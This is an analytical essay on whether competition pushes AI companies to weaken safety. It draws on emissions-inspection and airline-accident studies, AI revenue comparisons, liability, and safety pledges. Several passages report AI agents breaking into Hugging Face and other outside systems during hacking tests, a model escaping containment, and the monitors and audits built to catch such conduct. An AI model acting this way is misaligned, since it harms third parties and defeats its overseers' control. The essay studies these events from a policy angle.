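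The players also chose between options labelled Safe and Unsafe, and the instructions gave them the speed, the payment and the formula for the risk. An AI company considering cutting its tests has no such figures, and its managers may not think of a shorter schedule as unsafe. People inside a company can also object, as the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did before the April 2025 update that made the chatbot flatter users. Companies also have customers, regulators and a reputation to consider, while the players were anonymous and spent about 20 minutes on the experiment.

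Evidence about companies would have to come from their own behaviour, such as whether an AI company tests its next model for less time after a rival releases a better one. Outsiders would need to know how long each company's tests lasted to judge that.

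## When buyers reward safety and when they do not

Outsiders cannot see how long an AI company tests its models, but regulators in some older industries have kept detailed records for decades. New York State has the results of millions of vehicle emissions tests, and American authorities have records of airline accidents since the 1950s. Researchers have used both to study how competition and profits affect safety. Their findings are easiest to explain by asking whether buyers bear the harm and whether they can see the risk before paying.

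| | Buyer can see the risk | Buyer cannot see the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer bears the harm | Safer sellers win customers. Programmers avoid a coding assistant that often deletes files. | Safer sellers gain little until something goes wrong. Passengers can't tell which airline skimps on maintenance. |
| Other people bear the harm | Buyers may prefer the less safe seller. Drivers look for a garage that will pass a dirty car. | Buyers have little reason to ask. Few businesses check whether their AI supplier's model could help a stranger commit a crime. |

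Better information makes buyers choose safer products only in the top row, and in the bottom row it can help them find the less safe seller.

### Drivers who want a lenient inspector

New York licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want their cars to pass, even though other people have to breathe the exhaust. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient.

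*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 sites from 2007 to 2010. It compared pass rates at sites with more and fewer rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, adjusting for the area and for each car's make, model, age and mileage.

Each extra nearby rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7 per cent of cars fail, this means that slightly more than one in a hundred of the cars that would otherwise fail passes for each extra rival. The first rival seems to have about three times the effect of the average one. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no site had had a nearby rival.

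Garages have a good reason to be lenient, because drivers who failed a test were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same site the next year. On average 42 per cent of drivers return, so an 11 per cent fall would reduce that to about 37 per cent. The car website Edmunds estimated that servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year, about half of which would typically be gross profit. If returning drivers also had their repairs done at the garage, failing the Jeep would cost the garage about $50 a year in expected profit, nearly twice the higher test fee.

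Sites with many neighbours might pass more cars for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues looked at where the effect was strongest:

| Tests | Change in pass rate with each extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Sites open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Sites open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Luxury cars | No significant increase |
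| Sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

The most telling result is that competition raised pass rates only for older cars, where cheating was easier. A mechanic can erase the fault codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's own checks, which need many miles of driving to finish. New York let cars from 2000 or earlier pass with two checks unfinished, and newer cars with only one, so erasing the codes worked better on older cars. Competition also had no clear effect where customers were unlikely to leave, as with luxury car owners, or could not, as with an organisation's own fleet.

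Garages choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues don't claim to prove that competition caused the leniency. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these comparisons.

The fixed price probably made matters worse, because a strict garage could not make up for its strictness by charging less, the way the ethical firms in Dewatripont and Tirole's model can.

Some AI customers also want leniency. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). These violations may not all have been dangerous, but the estimate suggests that a company could gain about as much by not enforcing its rules as OpenAI gains from advertising.

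The inspection results also bear on plans to have outside evaluators check AI models. A developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator is like a driver choosing a garage, and the evaluator, like the garage, may want repeat business. Stricter standards may not help much if the evaluators stay lenient. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

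Competition does not always have this effect. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* found that firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. The two-question test suggests a possible reason. Workplace injuries cost the employer money through compensation, lost working time and higher wages for dangerous jobs, so a competitive firm has a reason to prevent them, whereas a garage loses nothing when a polluting car goes back on the road.

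### Passengers who cannot see the risk

Airline passengers have good reason to want safety, but they can't inspect the maintenance, and accidents are too rare for them to learn much from. Suppose two airlines each make 100,000 flights a year, one with 3.4 accidents per million flights and the other with 20 per cent fewer. The first will have an accident about every three years on average, and the second about every three years and eight months. Clearly distinguishing that gap from chance would take roughly 500 years of flying.

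An airline that is short of money can therefore save on maintenance or training without soon losing passengers. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She counted events that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft as accidents.

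Rose compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) the year before. She used the earlier margin because an accident reduces profits in the year it happens, so a same-year comparison would have confused cause and effect. Her statistical model was designed for counts of rare events and adjusted for flight length, the airline's experience, the share of international flights, conditions in Alaska and changes over time.

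Rose found that an airline operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, this would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 7 per cent of the time. The link became stronger and statistically clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own average over the years. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because some airlines had good managers, who both earned more and ran safer flights.

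In those comparisons, the same rise in margin was associated with about a fifth fewer accidents at small airlines and about 13 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones. The largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggests they may have had easier access to money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airline safety, may have supervised them more closely.

Rose's results suggest another way a rival's advantage could make a careful firm less safe. If an airline that just breaks even loses 5 per cent of its revenue to a rival and doesn't cut its costs, its margin falls by about five percentage points. On her main estimate, its accident rate would then rise by about 5 per cent, even if nobody there decided to copy the rival.

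A later study complicates this. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes research on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The safest airlines were doing either much better or much worse than in their recent past. For every 10 per cent that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, its chance of an accident was 7 per cent lower. The danger may therefore be greatest when a profit target is just within reach. Madsen, who did the analysis, doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to hit a target.

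Neither study means that airlines became more dangerous overall. In one of Rose's models, general progress cut accident rates by about 7 per cent a year, as large a change as the one associated with the whole 7.6-point difference in margin. She also found no rise in risk after 1978, when the government stopped controlling fares and routes and competition became fiercer. Safety regulation continued to apply to every airline.

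When failures are rare, AI buyers are in a similar position to passengers. A company that has used a model for a year without trouble has learned a lot about the model's everyday mistakes, but almost nothing about a failure that happens once in ten million tasks.

### Why Anthropic earned more than OpenAI

Anthropic's case suggests that firms do not always lose the market by refusing less safe practices. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has never sold an advertisement and gives no sign of planning to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents this structure as part of its commitment to AI safety.

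Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI reportedly had $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Within a year, Anthropic's revenue rose from about 40 per cent of OpenAI's to 170 per cent.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a provider $100 to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales. For sales through Microsoft's Azure, that share is 20 per cent, according to The Decoder.

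There are two ways to put them on the same footing. A source told Axios that leaving out the providers' cuts would lower Anthropic's figure by 6 to 10 per cent, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports. Alternatively, counting OpenAI's partner sales in full raises its annualized revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion, according to Mills. If the same proportions apply to the third quarter, the comparison looks like this:

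| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | 70% |
| Both by OpenAI's method | $15.3 to $16.0 billion | $10 billion | 53% to 60% |
| Both by Anthropic's method | $17.0 billion | $14 billion | 21% |

Accounting explains a good part of the gap, but Anthropic is ahead with or without adjusting for it. So a company can turn down advertising money and still overtake a rival that accepts it. Differences between the products mattered far more than the few per cent of revenue that Anthropic gave up by refusing ads.

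That counts against the simple selection story, but it doesn't show that customers pay for safety. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the biggest driver of its growth. By February the tool was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Programmers may have chosen it because it wrote better code, regardless of anything Anthropic said about safety.

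Most of Anthropic's revenue also comes from a part of the market where advertising and flattery matter less. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over the year to September, and about 250 of them at least $10 million. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Nolan reports. Such buyers pay for work done, and few would want ads in it. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* considers Claude "just not competitive" among consumers, where refusing ads costs the most.

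Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter also suggests that customers respond mainly to quality, since the company had not suddenly become less committed to safety. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when people disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by a new OpenAI model.

These customers do pay partly for a kind of safety, though. A business that lets an AI agent change its files or write to its clients will suffer if the agent makes a mistake, and it can try the agent on small jobs first. Such a business belongs in the top left of the table, like the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. Anthropic may well earn money by making its models more reliable for these customers, but that is weak evidence about whether they would pay to protect strangers.

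It is also hard to say how much safer Anthropic is. The company disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If even Anthropic expects investors to dislike such costs, it presumably doesn't think safety pays for itself.

Employees may reward safety more than customers do. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its mission, and the filing warns that they could leave if they felt the company was not living up to its values. A safer firm that can hire better researchers, or hire them for less, could offset a rival's advantage even if no customer cares about safety.

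### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Pentagon penalised an AI firm for seeking safety limits. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

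These limits would protect people other than the buyer, and the buyer could see the limits in advance. Like the drivers in New York, the buyer preferred a supplier that would ask less of it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, though it said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

The Pentagon has an argument that doesn't depend on wanting to do harm. Armed forces that rely on a model need to know it will work when they use it, and a supplier that can change the model or refuse a task could stop it from working. An appeals court accepted a version of this argument.

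The courts have disagreed. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

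The lost contract is worth at most slightly more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The designation could cost the company much more, because it can keep companies that work for the Pentagon from using Claude in that work. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government that dislikes a supplier's rules can restrict what other customers buy as well as take its own business elsewhere.

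Even so, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of the year to $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The dispute also publicized the company's limits, and within days Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Downloading the app is free, so its popularity is weak evidence that people will pay for limits that protect others. But the episode shows that a firm with many customers can refuse a powerful one without being ruined.

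### Making the seller pay

Liability changes the answer to the first question. If a court makes a company pay for the harm that its product does to others, the harm becomes a cost to the company, whether or not its customers care. A less safe practice then pays only if

*g* > *p* · *D*,

where *g* is what the company gains from the practice, *D* is the damages and penalties for the harm it causes, and *p* is the chance that the company has to pay them.

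Liability can therefore matter long before it threatens a company's survival. At OpenAI's current run rate, a practice that raises revenue by 1 per cent brings in $500 million a year, and expected damages of the same amount each year would cancel that gain. But if a dozen families each won $10 million from the company, it would pay a one-time total of $120 million.

OpenAI faces more than a dozen private lawsuits, and eight American states sued it on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants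 to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

Most of the alleged harm in these cases fell on users, who could not see the risk beforehand. The states would have to prove what the company knew and what the chatbot caused, which is difficult when many of the people harmed were already unwell. If the states succeeded, companies would have a reason to test for flattery even if users enjoy it.

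California's 16 November suit against OpenAI concerns harm to a third party. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave over an attack on another company, so without legal action OpenAI would have borne only part of the cost.

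Both *p* and *D* are uncertain for AI. The law has not settled who is responsible when an agent makes a costly mistake. Franzen reports that Anthropic warned that contracts limiting its liability might not hold up in court. Franzen also reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from the company in October about consumer protection and product safety. This uncertainty can make a cautious company more careful, but an optimistic one may assume it will never have to pay damages.

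A severe penalty can fail to deter if the chance of punishment is low. In 2010, New York revoked the licences of 66 inspection sites and suspended those of another 109. Together, these were about 1.5 per cent of the sites that Bennett and colleagues studied. Losing a licence was a severe penalty, but most lenient sites could expect to keep theirs.

### Volkswagen and Boeing survived

A sceptic could point out that some companies cause great harm, pay penalties and stay in business. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced their emissions only during official tests. Regulators exposed this in 2015, and in 2016 Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and Boeing is still one of the world's two main makers of large passenger jets.

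A penalty can make a practice unprofitable without destroying the firm, so a firm's survival doesn't show that liability failed. The emissions scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, or about €2,700 per affected car. If cheating had saved a hypothetical €500 per car, it would have lost money on average at any chance of exposure above about one in five. Volkswagen survived, but it stopped selling diesel cars in the United States.

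The case gives less reason to expect that cheating will be caught quickly. Volkswagen sold the cars for years before independent researchers measured their exhaust on the road and found far more pollution than in the official tests. Its managers may have thought their chance of being caught was well below one in five.

Boeing survived but lost a lot of business. Its deliveries fell from 806 airliners in 2018, about as many as its rival Airbus, to 348 in 2024, when Airbus delivered 766. It lost more than $35 billion from 2019 through 2024, though the pandemic, a strike and other faults contributed. Not all airlines could switch to Airbus, because it had years of orders waiting. The criminal fine in Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department was only $244 million. Much of the damage came from regulators, who kept the 737 MAX out of service in the United States for 20 months.

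Neither penalty guaranteed better conduct. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. A company can stop the practice that got it into trouble and still be careless elsewhere.

The objection is stronger when the harm would exceed what the company could pay. Suppose extra testing costs an AI company $50 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.10 to 0.09 per cent. The testing prevents $100 million in expected harm, twice what it costs. But if the company has only $130 billion to pay damages, the testing saves it just $13 million in expected payments, so it would do better financially to skip the test and risk bankruptcy. Insurance may not make up the difference, since Anthropic warns in its filing that a severe enough AI incident could cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover.

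## Safety commitments when rivals do not match them

A company bankrupted by a disaster it caused cannot pay for all the harm. Protection against the worst harms therefore depends heavily on what AI companies do beforehand, and their own published safety policies determine much of that. Most of these policies are unilateral commitments. The company writes the policy, judges whether it has followed it, and can change it at any time.

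### Cheap until it binds

A typical commitment is to hold back a dangerous model until safeguards are ready. In most years the company gives up nothing by this, because it has no model that dangerous. The commitment may even help the company by reassuring customers and attracting researchers who care about safety. It first costs the company sales when it builds a model that is dangerous enough to hold back, which is probably also its most capable model so far and the one it most wants to sell.

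Suppose the promise is worth 1 per cent of revenue a year in goodwill and easier hiring. In a year when keeping it makes the company three months late, it costs 9 per cent of revenue, the earlier illustrative figure for when AI progresses at twice its old speed. A company that expects such a year once in 20 years gains by making the promise. But when that year comes, breaking the promise saves 9 per cent at once and loses 1 per cent a year afterwards, so only a company that looks more than nine years ahead would keep it.

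What the public gets in return depends on the nearest rival. Say a company holds back a dangerous model for three months to finish its safeguards, and a rival will sell an equally dangerous model without safeguards as soon as it has one:

| Company's lead over its rival | Months before an unguarded model is on sale | Months the company spends behind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 | 0 |
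| 1 month | 1 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 3 |

The company loses three months of sales in every row. In a close race, it also loses customers to its rival, and the public benefits little or not at all.

The bottom row understates what restraint achieves, because a company's own model can do harm whatever its rivals sell. For example, it could escape from the developer's computers before anyone has bought it. Where such dangers add up across firms, a firm that delays removes its own share of them. In Gan's model, one lab of three acting alone achieves about 27 per cent of what a common rule would.

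If a company's safety commitments put it at too great a disadvantage, it can abandon its safer practice and rewrite its policy to match its rivals' in order to survive.

### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the policy's central promise was to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew the company's ability to handle them safely. With narrow exceptions, the promise did not depend on what other companies did.

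In February 2026 Anthropic changed this commitment. Under the new version, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, it would still delay developing or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on its models' risks.

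The company's reason essentially matched the bottom half of the table above. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accepts that the competitive pressure is real but blames the industry for it. He told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling broad regulation, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said, and he found Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety. The charge of stalling fits some companies better than others, and Anthropic endorsed California's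 2025 law on frontier AI before it passed.

The clause's wording is also a problem because it lets Anthropic's leaders decide whether they believe the company has a lead, and it gives no figure for "significant". In October 2026, a Claude model and an OpenAI model were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index. On that evidence, the clause would not have required Anthropic to delay anything, though a company's unreleased models may put it further ahead.

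The clause also depends on how capable rivals are, not how cautious they are. Suppose three equally capable companies have the same clause, and each would gladly wait if the other two did. All three are free to go ahead because none has a significant lead. The separate promise to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts does depend on rivals' caution and could raise standards, but only after another company has improved its own safety efforts.

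This looks like the milder version of Shleifer's argument, because Anthropic was in no danger of leaving the market when it made the change. Anthropic also did not yield to every commercial pressure, since it was refusing the Pentagon's terms at about the same time.

A weaker promise may also leave a company's conduct unchanged. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report saying that, with the safeguards it described, the company did not need to pause work on its most capable models. If Anthropic was right, its old policy would not have required a pause either.

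### Lowering safeguards after a rival does

Other policies set terms in advance for responding to rivals with weaker safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and stay more protective than the rival.

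Such clauses rely on *marginal risk*, the amount by which a model increases danger compared with some baseline, such as a world without AI models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, calls this approach sensible in general but objects to using a competitor's model as the baseline.

The case for relaxing safeguards when rivals have weaker ones is strongest for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unguarded model, so once a rival sells one, a second makes less difference. But GovAI points out that accidents, such as bad health advice and chatbots assisting suicide attempts, depend on how many people use a product. Suppose a careful company has 500 million users and one serious accident a year per million users, while a careless rival has 50 million users and two per million. Together they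 cause 600 accidents a year. If the careful company weakens its safeguards to match its rival's, the total rises to 1,100, even though people could already buy a model with equally weak safeguards.

A company may also misjudge its rival, because it has to estimate the capabilities of a model it did not build and the strength of safeguards it cannot fully see. If it overestimates the capabilities or underestimates the safeguards, it can weaken its own protections for no good reason, and the next company may then treat those weaker protections as its baseline.

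GovAI expects standards to erode in two ways. One defector could trigger the clauses of many companies at once. Or each company could accept slightly more risk than that of models already on the market, and these increases could accumulate unnoticed. If each new model is 5 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already on sale, the risk rises by 63 per cent after ten models.

These clauses may deter firms from cutting their safeguards. A firm that does so gains an edge only until its rivals respond, so it has less to gain if they respond quickly. In the earlier example of two racing teams, each gets 57 if both are careful and 48 if both are hasty, while a hasty team gets 68 against a careful one. If they raced repeatedly, a team that turned hasty would gain 11 in the first round compared with staying careful, but lose 9 in each later round if its rival copied it from the second round on,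 leaving it worse off overall by the third. But the threat would not deter a team if its rival needed a year to notice and the contest was nearly over by then.

*Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) reported on an outside review, which found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. They may have lowered their standards to match less careful rivals, but there could be other causes. For example, a company might drop a test because it turned out to measure nothing useful. Evidence of matching would have to come from the order of events, with one company weakening a protocol soon after a rival had done without it.

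### OpenAI paused while Anthropic did not

A month after that review, OpenAI slowed down on its own. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored these functions piece by piece. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

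OpenAI gave another reason, which concerned Astra, a model it was about to release. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it. A model at this level can, with suitable tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

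OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after adding security requirements. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It paused training again in September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported.

OpenAI wrote that the stricter security had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts' estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but that covers only the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in. The delay probably cost far more. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, with progress at twice its old speed, a company that is permanently two weeks late earns about 1.5 per cent less. For OpenAI, whose revenue was running at about $40 billion a year in August, this would be $600 million a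 year until it caught up.

Monitoring will cost money for longer than the pause did. OpenAI now has automated systems that check its models' activity during training for signs of unauthorised access or destructive behaviour. It estimates the overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. If the systems monitored a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, the checks would use 5 per cent of the total. A rival without these checks would have an advantage about as large as the one from advertising.

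OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks while its revenue trailed Anthropic's, which counts against the view that firms cannot hold back when they are behind. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese news article, that OpenAI's revenue had grown only 18 per cent from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, which disappointed some investors. Anthropic had just reported more than $11.5 billion. Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon but that the pause would affect later ones.

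Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. It had said days earlier that it had no need to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still kept its place at the frontier, since its model Astra was level with Claude on Epoch's index in October.

A large AI company can pause some of its most important work for weeks while its main rival continues, and still be level with that rival two months later. It is unclear how it would fare after six months. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop. The break-in started inside its research systems, and another one could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause.

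Whether OpenAI paused promptly is open to dispute. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported in July that some experts thought the company's policy might already have required it to stop developing the models involved in the break-in. Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's own account of why it paused. Liu reports that some people online suspect AI companies could cite safety as the reason for pausing a training run that was going badly.

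### Four rivals call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for "pacing" the development of the most advanced models. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the other leading developers responded the same day. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early in the afternoon. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

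Anthropic and OpenAI could each have slowed down that day without asking anyone. Connor Martin, interviewed in CFR's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure, since both companies were preparing to go public and AI stocks fell in the days after the essay. However, Altman said OpenAI would put off its share sale beyond 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

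David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the call for a slowdown was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the firms they are supposed to restrain. Sacks assumes that a sincere company would slow down even if its rivals did not, but the race models give reason to doubt this.

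Part of the plan did spread without an agreement. Amodei committed Anthropic unilaterally to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do it too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Here a rival copied a safer practice rather than a less safe one. Hosting evaluators costs very little compared with delaying a model, and a company that refused after its main rival had agreed would have been under pressure to explain why.

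Amodei wanted the leading companies to agree, with help from democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He did not propose that any company limit its pace alone.

### What six companies signed

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI in general. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

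| Layer | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the faults it finds |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
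| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes the faults |

These layers could reduce the advantage a company gains by neglecting internal safety. If all six companies pay for monitoring and audits, none falls behind by doing so. The independent committee could also help, because it gives engineers a way to warn directors who don't run the product.

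But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. Four rivals had publicly endorsed a slower pace seventeen days before the signing, but the accord that they or their companies signed lets each company set its own pace. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves.

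The signatories and their host disagreed about what came next. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Much depends on those standards, because an auditor who only checks that a company's controls work as intended can approve controls that were designed to do very little.

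### Four designs and the edge they leave

A safety promise protects the firm that makes it only if it changes what a rival gains by refusing. The main designs differ a good deal in this respect:

| Design | What a rival gains from the less safe practice | What the safer firm can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral promise | The whole edge | Bear the cost or drop the promise |
| Promise conditional on rivals | The whole edge, until the safer firm notices and matches | Lower its own safeguards |
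| Audited joint pledge | The edge minus the expected cost of exposure, and the whole edge from anything outside the pledge | Publicise the breach or leave the pledge |
| Common rule | Nothing, if the expected penalty is larger than the edge | Report the rival to the regulator |

Suppose a practice earns a rival $500 million a year, auditors have an even chance of discovering it, and exposure would cost the rival $300 million in lost customers and staff. Under a joint pledge, the rival would still expect to gain $350 million. A regulator with the same chance of discovering it would need to add a fine of at least $700 million to make the practice unprofitable. If the chance of discovery were only one in ten, the fine would have to be at least $4.7 billion.

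A pledge about speed would be the hardest to keep, because each firm has the most to gain by breaking it when the others comply. In Gan's model, labs that have all slowed to the common pace already have most of the safety that delay can provide. Another month of delay would add little safety, while a lab that sped up alone would greatly improve its chance of winning the prize. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would not hold.

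Conditional promises look better if they depend on a rival's conduct rather than on who is ahead. A firm that promises to wait as long as its rival waits gives that rival a reason to be careful. If the firm instead promises to wait as long as it is ahead, the rival has a reason to catch up.

Supporters of a common rule tend to pass over its drawbacks. Regulators can choose the wrong requirement and be slow to correct it, and Han and colleagues found conditions in which requiring caution everywhere would make society worse off. Compliance also takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $50 million audit takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with $50 billion and 5 per cent at one with $1 billion. A rule meant to stop less safe firms from crowding out safer ones could therefore crowd out a small, safe firm. Exempting small firms avoids this but lets some of them keep the less safe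 practice, so it works best where danger rises with size.

### Checking whether companies comply

Even companies that want to comply need to verify that the others are complying. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms advancing towards a dangerous threshold find it harder to sustain a slowdown if they can hide their capabilities from each other.

Some promises are fairly easy to check. An evaluator on site can find out whether a monitoring system is running and whether anyone responds to its alerts. The speed of research is harder to verify because companies use the same chips for research and for serving customers. A data centre's power consumption shows that the chips are busy but not what they are being used for, so an evaluator would need the company's internal records.

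Whether a model will behave safely is the hardest thing to verify. Freedman told Axios that the length and strength of efforts like OpenAI's would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company. Two honest companies could examine similar evidence and reach different conclusions, as OpenAI and Anthropic may have done in August.

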